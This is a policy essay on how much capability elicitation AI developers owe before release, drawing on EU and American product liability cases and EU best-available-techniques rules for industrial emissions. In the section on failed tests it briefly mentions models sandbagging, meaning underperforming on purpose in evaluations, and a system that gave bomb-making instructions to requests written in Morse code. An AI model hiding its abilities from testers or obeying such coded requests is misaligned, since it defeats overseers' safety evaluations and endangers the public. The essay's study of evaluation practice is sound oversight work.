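# Judging capability elicitation by the methods of its day: precedents in product liability and environmental law

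## Why "enough" elicitation may need a date

Capability elicitation is the technical work of getting an AI model to perform as well as it can. Developers of the most advanced models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon, and use the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Those results depend on how hard the testers tried. A model that fails when asked one plain question may succeed after testers reword the question, give the model software tools, allow it more computing time or train it a little further on similar tasks (fine-tuning). Under-elicitation is testing that shows less capability than the testers could have drawn out.

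There is no agreed point at which a developer has tried hard enough to elicit a model's capabilities. Product liability law and environmental law have dealt with a similar problem. Some products turn out to have dangers that nobody could have detected when they went on sale, and factories install pollution controls that engineers later improve on. Both fields contain rules that judge conduct by the knowledge or methods of a stated time, not by what people learned later. Such a rule is a dated standard, and that time is its reference date.

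### One model, two scores

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the usual elicitation methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They include prompts that encourage a model to plan, access to a command line or the internet, and picking the best of several answers. Others are scaffolds, which are programs that lead a model through rounds of action and correction, and set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise each other's work. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and cites research estimating that the gains are comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

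The simplest technique is to let the model work for longer. Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and testers normally cap how many a model may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports one recent model's time horizon on a set of hacking exercises under two caps. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which the model has an 80% chance of success. It rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million.

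The model was the same in both tests, but someone who saw only the first figure would have thought it much less capable at hacking than it was. The stronger test was also fairly ordinary. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an earlier set of runs with the same 50-million-token limit, in which an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The total cost is higher because a sound estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each.

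### Why a test that finds nothing settles little

When a model completes a task, the tester knows that it can, but a failure shows only that this attempt failed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish a lower bound on capability and never an upper one, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its optimum. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a published claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one test configuration if it omits how the testers elicited the performance.

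Testers who keep adding effort until the score stops rising may reach their budget limit first. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven sets of test problems, mostly with far larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. On FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points on average. On AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they hit the 50-million-token limit, so the researchers did not find where scores would level off.

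On HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, by contrast, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. But letting models submit further answers raised results by about 14 points over their first submission, so the plateau applied to one way of spending effort and not necessarily to others. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak gains as a property of their protocol, which does not rule out larger gains with different scaffolds or tools. A plateau is decent evidence that more of the same will not help, but poor evidence about techniques nobody has tried.

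Models may also underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Fine-tuning might bring out the hidden ability if humans can supply examples of the task done well. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this fails for abilities beyond human knowledge, such as finding a kind of security flaw that no human has identified, because nobody has examples to train on.

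Broader reviews of the field agree. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, also concludes that current methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment.

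### Where could a tester stop?

If a model's failure at a task never proves that it can't do the task, a critic can always demand another round of testing. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that there will always be some way to improve the model's performance, and so "there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". It calls the right amount an open question.

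The question is pressing because elicitation gets more expensive as it continues. On its hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same absolute amount, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so stopping at 10 million would have saved money but missed them. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a threshold that matters for risk. These figures are for hacking tasks, and AISI cautions that some software engineering work may not show the same steady gains.

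Evaluators have suggested ways to choose a cut-off. Irregular, a firm that worked with AISI on these experiments, proposes tracking the cost per success, which is total spending on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure should fall as larger budgets produce more successes, then rise once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway, and a tester could stop near the lowest point. That is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it finds the budget at which successes are cheapest, and an attacker with one valuable target may pay more. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing, but this approach has the same difficulty with plateaus.

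The most serious alternative to judging elicitation by a date is judging it by what an attacker would do. Google DeepMind defines elicitation by the enhancement that a motivated bad actor would carry out, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes one policy that ties testing effort to the resources of the attackers it considers relevant. The reviewers liked this connection but wanted more detail about those resources. That detail is hard to get for the strongest attackers because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, information about the full abilities of states is secret.

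Attackers also improve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, so anyone can keep working on it. Scaffolds and training methods might get radically better, and one developer probably cannot match the work of the entire machine-learning research community. Therefore, a rule that requires developers to try as hard as an attacker would needs to specify when the attacker is acting and with which methods.

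### Splitting what a test missed

Under a dated standard, the person judging a test asks whether the tester did what the methods of the time allowed, not whether the model was in fact harmless. An investigator may be able to answer this. If the developer has kept the model, the investigator can list the techniques that testers had at the reference date, apply them and compare the results with the original ones.

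The distinction can be written as simple arithmetic. Attainable capability is the best result that any method, including methods nobody has invented yet, could get from the model. Demonstrated capability is the result that the tester obtained. What the test missed is the difference, and it has two parts:

attainable capability − demonstrated capability = effort shortfall + method gap

- effort shortfall = best result possible with the methods of the reference date − result obtained
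- method gap = attainable capability − best result possible with the methods of the reference date

The equation holds for any reference date because the best result possible at that date is added once and subtracted once.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks in March and the model solves 30. A thorough tester using the methods available in March would have got it to solve 45. Two years later, the same model solves 70 with a better scaffold, and no method will ever do better. The March test therefore missed 40 tasks, 15 because of effort shortfall and 25 because of the method gap. Under a dated standard, the developer is responsible only for the 15. If it had reached 45, it would have met the standard, even if everyone agreed that a model able to solve 50 such tasks was too dangerous to release.

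The reference date affects how many tasks count toward the shortfall and how many toward the gap. By the following March, methods might have improved enough for a thorough tester to reach 60. If a court used that month as its reference date, the shortfall would be 30 tasks and the gap 10. The developer would look twice as negligent, although the model and the original test would be the same.

A date fixes which methods count but not how much a tester must use them. In AISI's example, the difference between 40 minutes and four hours is an effort shortfall only if the rule required testers to use 50 million tokens per task. Scores also tend to rise slightly with every doubling of the token budget, so "the best result possible" can't be measured without some limit on that budget.

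It is also hard to decide what counts as a new method. Barnett and Thiergart credit a new scaffolding approach with raising one model's single-attempt success rate on a hacking test from 5% to 71%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes the gains from the same project to techniques including tool use and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step), both of which testers already had. If the techniques were available but nobody had combined them, a developer would call the missed capability a method gap, while a claimant would call it a shortfall. A workable standard has to define whether untried combinations of existing techniques count as new methods.

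The method gap is also hard to measure. Nobody can observe attainable capability directly, so later discoveries can establish a minimum size for the gap but never a maximum.

### Three legal jobs for the same kind of rule

A dated standard can have quite different effects depending on where the law puts it. In product liability, it can be a defence against paying damages. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes producers liable for harm from defective products without requiring the injured person to prove carelessness. A producer can generally escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This development-risk defence applies after someone has suffered harm.

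A dated standard can also be the test of fault itself. The directive leaves fault-based claims to the national law of member states (recital 9). In an ordinary fault claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant took less care than it should have, and the methods of the day help determine how much care was required. In a claim about elicitation, the claimant would have to identify a technique that a careful tester would have used and that the developer skipped.

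Environmental regulators apply dated standards in advance, as permit conditions. Under the European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010), which covers industrial emissions, official conclusions on the best available techniques (BAT) are "the reference for setting the permit conditions", and authorities may set stricter ones. Authorities can take enforcement action against an operator that falls short even if nobody has suffered harm or brought a claim. For AI, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes among its proposals licences for deploying the most capable models, and such a licence could carry a similar condition on elicitation.

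The precedents therefore cannot be applied to AI as a single rule. The burden of proof alone could decide many disputes. If the evidence leaves it unclear whether the methods available in March could have exposed a dangerous ability, a developer relying on the development-risk defence would lose, because it had to prove that they could not, while under a fault rule the injured person would lose. This difference matters a good deal because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves and victims struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice.

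The two areas of law also set different standards. The product defence depends on what the knowledge of the time could reveal. Under the European Union directive on industrial emissions, a technique counts as "available" only if it is reasonably accessible to the operator, taking costs and advantages into account. A regulator who accepts such a technique allows a plant to run but does not decide who must pay if the plant hurts someone. A developer that claimed immunity from damages because it had used affordable, widely accepted testing methods would be relying on environmental law's easier standard to get the protection offered by product law.

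## Product liability: what could have been known when the product was sold

The development-risk defence dates from 1985, when Directive 85/374 set common European rules on defective products. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, and the producer can then use the defence to avoid liability.

European lawmakers disagreed about the defence from the start. Izquierdo Grau (2024), in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces it to thalidomide, a drug that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and caused malformations in about 4,000 babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. In 1976 the European Commission proposed that producers should pay even for defects that the science of the time could not detect. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed to exempt producers from liability for such defects. As a compromise, the 1985 directive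 included the defence but let member states leave it out.

### The wording of the defence

Under Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive, a producer is not liable if it proves that, when it first supplied the product, "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered". The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (Directive 2024/2853) is due to replace the 1985 directive on 9 December 2026. Its Article 11(1)(e) keeps a similar defence, under which the producer must prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered".

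The reference date is the day the product went on the market, though the new directive also mentions the period when the maker still controls it. For an AI model, the relevant date is therefore the release, not the end of testing. If a developer finished testing in March and released the model in June, a scaffold published in May would count as something the developer could have known about.

Under both directives, a defect is a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under-elicitation is a fault in the testing, so it is not itself a defect. A model that can break into hospital computers would, for example, be defective if it lacked adequate safeguards. A developer that knew about this ability but had no means of controlling it could not use the defence, which covers only dangers that nobody could find.

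Because the producer bears the burden of proof, a developer would need to show that no accessible method could have revealed the dangerous ability when it released the model. A developer that had deleted the model or its test records would struggle to show this.

The new directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The developer can contest these presumptions.

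The new directive expressly treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. As Izquierdo Grau explains, lawyers had long debated whether the 1985 directive covered software. That debate still matters for existing models because the 1985 directive continues to govern products that were already on the market. The new directive covers only certain harms to individuals, mainly injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. A company could not use it to recover its own losses after an attacker used an AI model to break into its network.

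Member states have been slow to turn the directive into national law. According to a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had prepared drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no visible progress.

The German parliament has since passed a bill to modernise product liability law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the vote for 8 October, and the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the bill passed that week. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. If a state misses the deadline for implementing the directive, an injured person there generally cannot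 rely on the directive itself against a private company.

### Whose knowledge counts

The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) is the main authority on whose knowledge counts. The United Kingdom had written the defence into a 1987 statute in its own words, which let a producer escape liability if a maker of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into ordinary negligence, since a company might escape by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

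The court dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission could not point to any British ruling that read the statute that way. It also explained that, under the defence, courts must look at the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", and not at what the particular producer knew or what its industry normally did. The law presumes that the producer had this knowledge, but knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The court left national judges to work out what "accessible" means.

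Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court on the case, had offered an example that Mr Justice Burton quoted in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), an English High Court case about infected blood. In it, an American university researcher discovers a defect and publishes the finding in an international journal in English. An academic in Manchuria makes a similar discovery but publishes it in Chinese, in a local journal that never leaves the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about the Manchurian study. But he also thought a risk was no longer unforeseeable once there was even one isolated scientific opinion that the product might be dangerous.

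If courts applied this ruling to elicitation, they would judge a developer against the best accessible methods anywhere, not against its own team's skill or its competitors' habits. A single public paper showing that a scaffold works might be enough to set that standard, even if most testers had ignored it. The language barrier in Tesauro's example has also weakened. Izquierdo Grau notes that good machine translation makes it harder for a producer to plead ignorance.

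The defence sets no obvious limit on how much a producer must spend to discover a defect. Tesauro's proposed test of reasonableness concerned whether information had a real chance to circulate, not how much a producer would have to spend on using it. If a dangerous ability appears only when testers allow a billion tokens per task, a claimant could argue that it was discoverable when the product was sold, because everyone knew how to raise the token limit. A court might well limit the spending required, but the developer would have to persuade it to do so.

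### Methods that a company keeps secret

Burton found the Manchurian example hard to apply because, he said, a producer ought to look in Manchuria if it were famous for the product in question. He suggested that unpublished research kept inside a company's own laboratory was a better example of inaccessible knowledge. The question did not arise in his case, so the suggestion does not bind other courts.

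The treatment of secret knowledge matters for AI because developers do much of their elicitation work in private. Suppose one developer has a secret fine-tuning method that exposes a dangerous ability, and a competitor releases a model with the same ability without finding it. On Burton's view, the competitor could still use the defence. Other developers would therefore be held to a lower standard as leading companies kept more of their methods secret.

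The company that owns the secret method is a harder case. Under Recital 52 of the new directive, courts should consider accessible knowledge and not "the actual knowledge of the economic operator in question". Taken literally, this might allow a developer that knew its model was dangerous to escape liability by arguing that its own method was secret and therefore not part of the accessible state of knowledge.

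A court would probably reject that argument, because the recital seems designed to stop producers from pleading ignorance, and a company clearly has access to its own research. But nobody should have to rely on that reading, and a rule written for elicitation could state that a developer's private methods count against that developer.

### Infected blood

*A and Others v The National Blood Authority* is the most important precedent for elicitation. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products after 1 March 1988, when the British statute took effect. About one bag of blood in a hundred carried the virus. Both sides agreed that the blood authorities knew some of their blood was infected, but the authorities argued that they had no way of telling which bags were.

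The parties disagreed about what a producer must prove to be undiscoverable. The authorities said a producer need only prove this of the defect in the particular bag. They accepted that they knew of the general risk, but said a producer should still escape liability if no accessible knowledge could have helped it find the infected bag. The claimants replied that the defence covers only dangers that nobody has identified. They argued that once a producer knows its product sometimes carries a defect, it can stop selling the product or sell it at its own risk.

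Each side argued that the other's reading of Article 7(e) required extra words. The claimants said that the authorities' reading required the defect to be discoverable "in the product in question". The authorities said that the claimants' reading replaced the existence of a defect with the risk of one. Burton thought neither point settled the matter.

Other sources gave the claimants better support. The directive's negotiators had repeatedly described the defence as a rule about unknown or unforeseeable risks. Tesauro had written that producers must bear foreseeable risks, against which they can protect themselves by doing more research or buying insurance. Insurance is useful even when no amount of research would identify the defective item. In an earlier English case about a burst condom, the judge had remarked that the defence did not suit "a defect of a known character" merely because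 no test could find it every time.

Germany's Federal Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 1995, in a case about a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a hairline crack. The court rejected the defence even though the factory had used the latest technology and inspected its bottles in seven ways.

Burton ruled for the claimants. According to *The Hepatitis C case*, a summary by the law firm CMS, he reasoned that the producers knew the defect might be present, so it did not matter that they could not detect it in individual products. For elicitation, the ruling suggests that if a developer already knew that models of this kind often have dangerous abilities that tests miss, it could not escape liability by proving that no test of the time would have revealed such an ability in its particular model.

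Two years earlier, in *Scholten v The Foundation Sanquin of Blood Supply* (1999), the County Court of Amsterdam had reached the opposite result on similar facts. Burton describes the case in the judgment reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. Scholten had received blood containing HIV. The supplier had screened it, but the donor had caught the virus so recently that the test could not yet detect it. The court held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect blood without HIV. However, Scholten lost because the court accepted the supplier's development-risk defence.

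These cases are hard to reconcile on the ground that only the English authorities knew about the risk, because the Dutch supplier had estimated it at one in a million. That is far lower than the one in a hundred in the English case, but neither side's interpretation there depended on how often the defect occurred. If other courts followed the Dutch approach, a developer would have a defence whenever no accessible method could have revealed the ability in the specific model it released.

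The difference is large in the earlier example of the model tested in March, which did much better at hacking with a scaffold invented two years later. Suppose an attacker uses that scaffold to disable a hospital's computers, a patient is hurt, and the ability behind the attack falls within the method gap. The developer would not have to pay under the Dutch approach, but probably would under the English one if the patient could show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

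### Is a known risk of error a known defect?

The case for applying the blood ruling to AI can be set out in four steps:

1. Developers know from published research that elicitation often misses some of a model's abilities.
2. They cannot tell whether their tests have missed a dangerous ability in a particular model.
3. A producer that knows its products may carry a defect cannot excuse itself by saying that it could not tell which ones did.
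4. Therefore, a developer cannot use the defence when its model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested.

The work of Barnett and Thiergart and of McFadyen and colleagues supports the first two steps, and the English ruling is the third. The conclusion does not follow from these steps alone, because the first is about errors in tests and the third is about defects in products. It follows only if knowing about the errors amounts to knowing about the defect.

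A developer would have a good argument against this. Every drug company in 1957 knew that new medicines sometimes have unnoticed side effects. If that general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, no drug company could ever use it, even though lawmakers had drugs such as thalidomide in mind when they debated it. Makers of almost any other new product would also lose the defence, because every engineer knows that tests are imperfect. An interpretation under which the defence is almost never available is unlikely to be right.

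The claimants in the blood case did not go that far. They accepted that the defence would protect the producer of a pioneering product if it had a harmful characteristic that nobody had yet identified. They won because doctors and the blood authorities already knew that some donated blood transmitted hepatitis.

The result therefore depends on how precisely the danger has to be described. "Tests sometimes miss things" is too vague because it applies to everything. "This model can disable this hospital's computers" is too precise because a producer would escape liability until someone had found the defect in the very item that caused the harm. Burton rejected that approach. An intermediate description best matches the blood case: "models of this kind can often do more hacking than tests show".

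On that description, the inference is fairly strong for hacking, because researchers have published evidence about the type of danger, the type of testing error and even the size of the error in comparable models. The inference is much weaker for an ability that no one has thought to test for. The bomb-making instructions that one system gave to users who wrote in Morse code are an intermediate case. A court would want to know whether anyone had already reported that coded requests could get past a model's safeguards.

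Blood also differs from AI models in that one bag in 100 is infected, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights. A developer could argue that its model is a new design that nobody has sold before, not part of a known group of products in which a few are defective. Burton's reasoning weakens this argument. He declined to decide the case by classifying the infection as a manufacturing or design defect, because the directive contains no such categories. But the claimant would still need to show that the new model was similar enough to earlier ones for their dangers to count as known dangers of the new one. That may be easy for the next version of an existing model but difficult for one built very differently.

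A developer might also argue that a well-known risk does not make its model defective. People cannot expect alcohol to be harmless, so its ordinary dangers do not make it defective. Likewise, if everyone knows that AI models may be more capable than tests suggest, perhaps nobody is entitled to expect otherwise. But specialists can know about a risk that the public does not. The Dutch court found that the danger of HIV in screened blood was not general knowledge, although the supplier knew about it. According to recital 31 of the new directive, a producer also cannot make a defective product safe just by warning people about its dangers. And the injured hospital patient may never have used the model or read anything about it.

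European courts might not follow the English ruling. Burton was a single trial judge interpreting the 1985 directive, and he acknowledged that *Commission v United Kingdom* had not addressed the question before him. The new text refers to "the defectiveness" where the old one referred to "the existence of the defect", but the change does not clearly favour either side.

Recital 32 gives claimants some help by providing that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. But the recital is about when a product is defective, so a developer could accept it and still rely on the defence. Izquierdo Grau, who analysed the Commission's 2022 proposal for the directive, argues that lawmakers should abolish the defence for AI products or that courts should interpret it very narrowly. Otherwise, in his view,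 manufacturers could use the unpredictability of AI to avoid liability.

Oddly, under the English approach, a developer that tested its model thoroughly and one that barely tested it could both lose the defence over the same ability. The careful developer would still be less likely to cause harm and better placed to answer a negligence claim. But the defence would no longer help it decide how much elicitation was enough, and would mainly determine who pays for the harm when even good elicitation fails.

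### Two American meanings of "state of the art"

American courts have faced many of the same problems under the name "state of the art". The phrase causes confusion because lawyers use it to ask both whether anyone could have known about the danger when the company sold the product and whether the company could have made a safer product then. The law also varies from state to state.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court took the extreme position that manufacturers could not defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have known of a danger when the product was sold. Workers who had become ill after handling asbestos had sued its manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers replied that nobody had known about the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s. In rejecting this defence, the court reasoned that strict liability concerns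 the product and not the manufacturer's conduct, and that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices. It also doubted that juries could reliably decide what scientists might have discovered decades earlier.

The court also reasoned that what an industry can know at a given date depends partly on how much it has spent on safety research, and that companies have less reason to look for unknown dangers if they do not have to pay for them. This reasoning is particularly relevant to AI. Applying *Beshada* to elicitation would remove the reference date. A developer would be liable for failing to warn about an ability that no method could have revealed at the time, and would have a strong incentive to pay for better methods.

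The court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had taken an antibiotic as a small child, and it had permanently discoloured her teeth. The court held that a manufacturer has to warn only about dangers it knew or should have known about, given the information reasonably available or obtainable when it sold the drug. It confined *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case. However, it required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been available, because manufacturers usually know more about their products than the people those products injure.

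*Feldman* covers knowledge that was reasonably "obtainable", so a developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody had yet published evidence of a dangerous ability if a reasonable test would have produced that evidence. This standard is still easier on developers than the one in *Commission v United Kingdom*, where the European court looked to the most advanced accessible knowledge.

In cases about feasible design, courts ask what the manufacturer could have done about a known danger. In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), a man fell out of his motorboat after it hit a tree stump. The empty boat circled back and its propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch that stopped the engine when the driver fell out. The Texas Supreme Court allowed the jury to consider whether such a switch had been feasible when the company sold the boat in 1973. Feasibility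 included scientific knowledge, cost and the practical difficulty of adding the device.

The inventor of one of these switches, a cord connecting the driver to a device on the ignition key, had started work on it only in late 1972. He testified that it had required no technical breakthroughs. The jury nevertheless found that the boat was not defective, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict. For elicitation, this suggests that a new combination of techniques is not necessarily feasible just because each technique was available. The court would consider whether testers could realistically have combined them at the time.

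Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of American law by judges, lawyers and academics that courts often follow but do not have to, takes a similar approach. In the passage that legalguide.ie reproduces, a design is defective if "a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. According to the official comments, the alternative may count even if no manufacturer had used it, provided that experts can show it was practical. By analogy, a claimant could criticise a developer for omitting a test that no other developer had run, but would need an expert to explain how the developer could have run it with the tools of the time.

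The analogy is limited because elicitation tests a model and is not part of its design. Since its purpose is to discover what the model can do, elicitation mostly bears on whether the danger was knowable. Whether a safer design was feasible matters afterwards, when the developer decides whether to add safeguards or withhold the model. A developer that confused these two questions might argue that elicitation would have been pointless because no good safeguard existed. The lack of a safeguard would not excuse its failure to discover the danger, especially since it could have withheld the model.

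### Why common practice is not enough

Companies often defend themselves by saying that they did what everyone else in their industry did. The classic answer comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American negligence case about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working radio receivers, so their captains did not hear the warnings. The owners pointed out that the industry had not generally adopted radios.

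In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy without radios. He accepted that reasonable care usually matches common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Suitable radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and they could have saved the barges. The ruling gives claimants a good argument against the usual limits on elicitation, since larger token budgets often reveal more capability and were fairly cheap in AISI's hacking tests. A developer that stopped at a low limit when the risk was serious could not excuse itself just by showing that its competitors did the same.

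The ruling in *The T.J. Hooper* is somewhat narrower than its most famous sentence suggests. Hand also noted that there was no settled custom, because some tugs had radios and others did not. A claimant would therefore have an easier case against a developer if at least one competitor was already using the better method. The ruling concerned devices that anyone could buy, so it would not oblige a developer to use a method that another company kept secret.

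Common practice also counts differently in the two kinds of claim. In an American negligence case, it is evidence of reasonable care, but a court may find the whole industry careless. Under the European development-risk defence, it does not excuse a producer. Tesauro wrote that a manufacturer cannot escape liability just because nobody else in its industry takes the necessary precautions. The European Court of Justice likewise refused to judge what producers could have known by their industry's safety standards.

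## Environmental law: how a technique comes to count as best available

Unlike courts, regulators who license factories have to decide in advance what a whole industry should be able to do, and write it down precisely enough for an inspector to check. European law does this through best available techniques (BAT), and American law uses several different tests.

### "Best", "available" and "techniques"

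Article 3(10) of the 2010 directive on industrial emissions defines best available techniques (BAT) as "the most effective and advanced stage in the development of activities" and of the methods for operating them. The techniques must also be practical enough to serve as a basis for permit limits. The European Commission's guidance, *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012), repeats this definition and explains how experts should apply it.

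"Techniques" includes both equipment and the way an operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and dismantles an installation, so a power station that buys an excellent filter but never cleans it is not using BAT. An equivalent definition for elicitation would count the tester's skill, the token budget and the number of attempts as part of the method, along with the scaffold.

Most of the limits on what counts as a best available technique come from the word "available". A technique is available if it is mature enough for use in the relevant sector, economically and technically viable given its costs and advantages, and reasonably accessible to the operator. It does not have to be in use locally. The evidence can come from a single plant anywhere in the world, but the experts must then examine carefully whether the technique would suit the rest of the sector.

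One accessible publication may be enough to defeat the development-risk defence, but it would not make a technique available, because the technique also has to be ready for industrial use. The experts consider cost for the whole sector, so one company's shortage of money matters little. If the same approach applied to elicitation, a small developer of a very capable model could not easily argue that it could not afford thorough testing.

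"Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, so the best technique isn't always the one that emits the least of a single pollutant. For example, the catalysts that remove nitrogen oxides from flue gas need ammonia, some of which escapes up the chimney, so European rules limit ammonia emissions too. Elicitation also has trade-offs. Fine-tuning a model on dangerous tasks may reveal more than prompting would, but it also creates a more dangerous copy that someone could steal.

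### From plant data to a permit limit

Nitrogen oxides from coal-fired power stations show how such a general definition becomes a number. These gases form when fuel burns at high temperatures, and they irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

The process starts with an exchange of information between member states, industry, environmental groups and the European Commission. A Commission bureau in Seville runs the exchange, and each sector has a technical working group of experts from all these parties. When the group revises an existing document, its members first list what they want to examine, then agree at a kick-off meeting which data to collect. They then gather figures on what individual plants emit, under what operating conditions and at what cost.

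The guidance calls for a clear cut-off for this evidence about 11 months after work begins, and the group accepts later material only in exceptional cases, so the cut-off is in effect the reference date. Even in a simple review, the final draft follows 13 to 18 months later, so the document is already more than a year out of date when the experts finish it. This delay would matter far more for AI than for boilers, where it makes little difference.

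The bureau uses the data to draft a BAT reference document, which describes the sector's techniques and their measured performance, side effects and costs. The working group comments on the drafts and tries to reach agreement at a final meeting, but it does not need unanimity. The document records members' objections to the outcome under their organisation's name, provided they supported them in time with technical or economic evidence.

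Most of the reference document is descriptive, and only the chapter of BAT conclusions has legal force. A forum of states, industry and campaign groups gives its opinion on the document, a committee of member states votes on the conclusions, and the Commission adopts them. For large combustion plants, the forum gave its opinion in October 2016, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/1442* (2017) established the conclusions the following July. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2021 because the committee had voted under the wrong rules, and the Commission adopted the conclusions again later that year.

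The 2017 conclusions list several options for reducing nitrogen oxides from coal, which a plant can use alone or together. The simplest are better control of combustion and burners that form less nitrogen oxide. A plant can also inject ammonia or urea into the hot flue gas, or pass the flue gas and ammonia over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The conclusions also note where each option does not fit. Catalysts, for instance, are not generally applicable to plants with a heat input below 100 megawatts.

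The conclusions then give a range of emissions for these techniques. For an existing boiler that burns pulverised coal and has a heat input of at least 300 megawatts, the yearly average range is 65 to 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre of flue gas. For a new boiler of the same kind, it is 65 to 85 milligrams.

The working group sets the lower end of a range at the best performance that any plant in its data achieved with BAT in normal operation. Because a plant that does best on one measure may not do best on others, the group may leave that plant out, but it has to explain why. The upper end reflects the spread of results among plants using BAT. The operators of a power station at 65 and one at 150 can therefore both claim to be using BAT.

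National or local authorities turn the range into a limit when they write a plant's permit. Under the European Union's 2010 directive, they must derive the limit from BAT "without prescribing the use of any technique or specific technology". An operator may stay below the limit in some other way, but it cannot avoid the measurement, because an automatic instrument normally records nitrogen oxides continuously.

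An operator could lower the reading by letting more air into the flue gas, so the conclusions correct every measurement to a standard oxygen content, which is 6% for coal:

corrected emission = measured emission × (21 − 6) ÷ (21 − measured oxygen percentage)

The 21 is roughly the percentage of oxygen in air. If a plant averages 140 milligrams over the year but its flue gas contains 9% oxygen, the corrected figure is 140 × 15 ÷ 12 = 175 milligrams, which exceeds a limit of 150.

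If no BAT conclusions cover an activity, the authority has to work out the best techniques itself after consulting the operator. The best methods of the day are also only a minimum, because the permit must contain additional measures if those methods would not keep the local air or water within a legal quality standard.

### The lax end of the range

Under the 2010 directive, authorities only had to set limits that kept emissions within the range, so they could allow an existing coal plant the full 150 milligrams. The European Parliament and Council revised that directive in *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024). In recital 29, they criticised the practice of setting limits at "the laxest end of the range", which they said had jeopardised environmental protection and discouraged leading companies from adopting more effective techniques.

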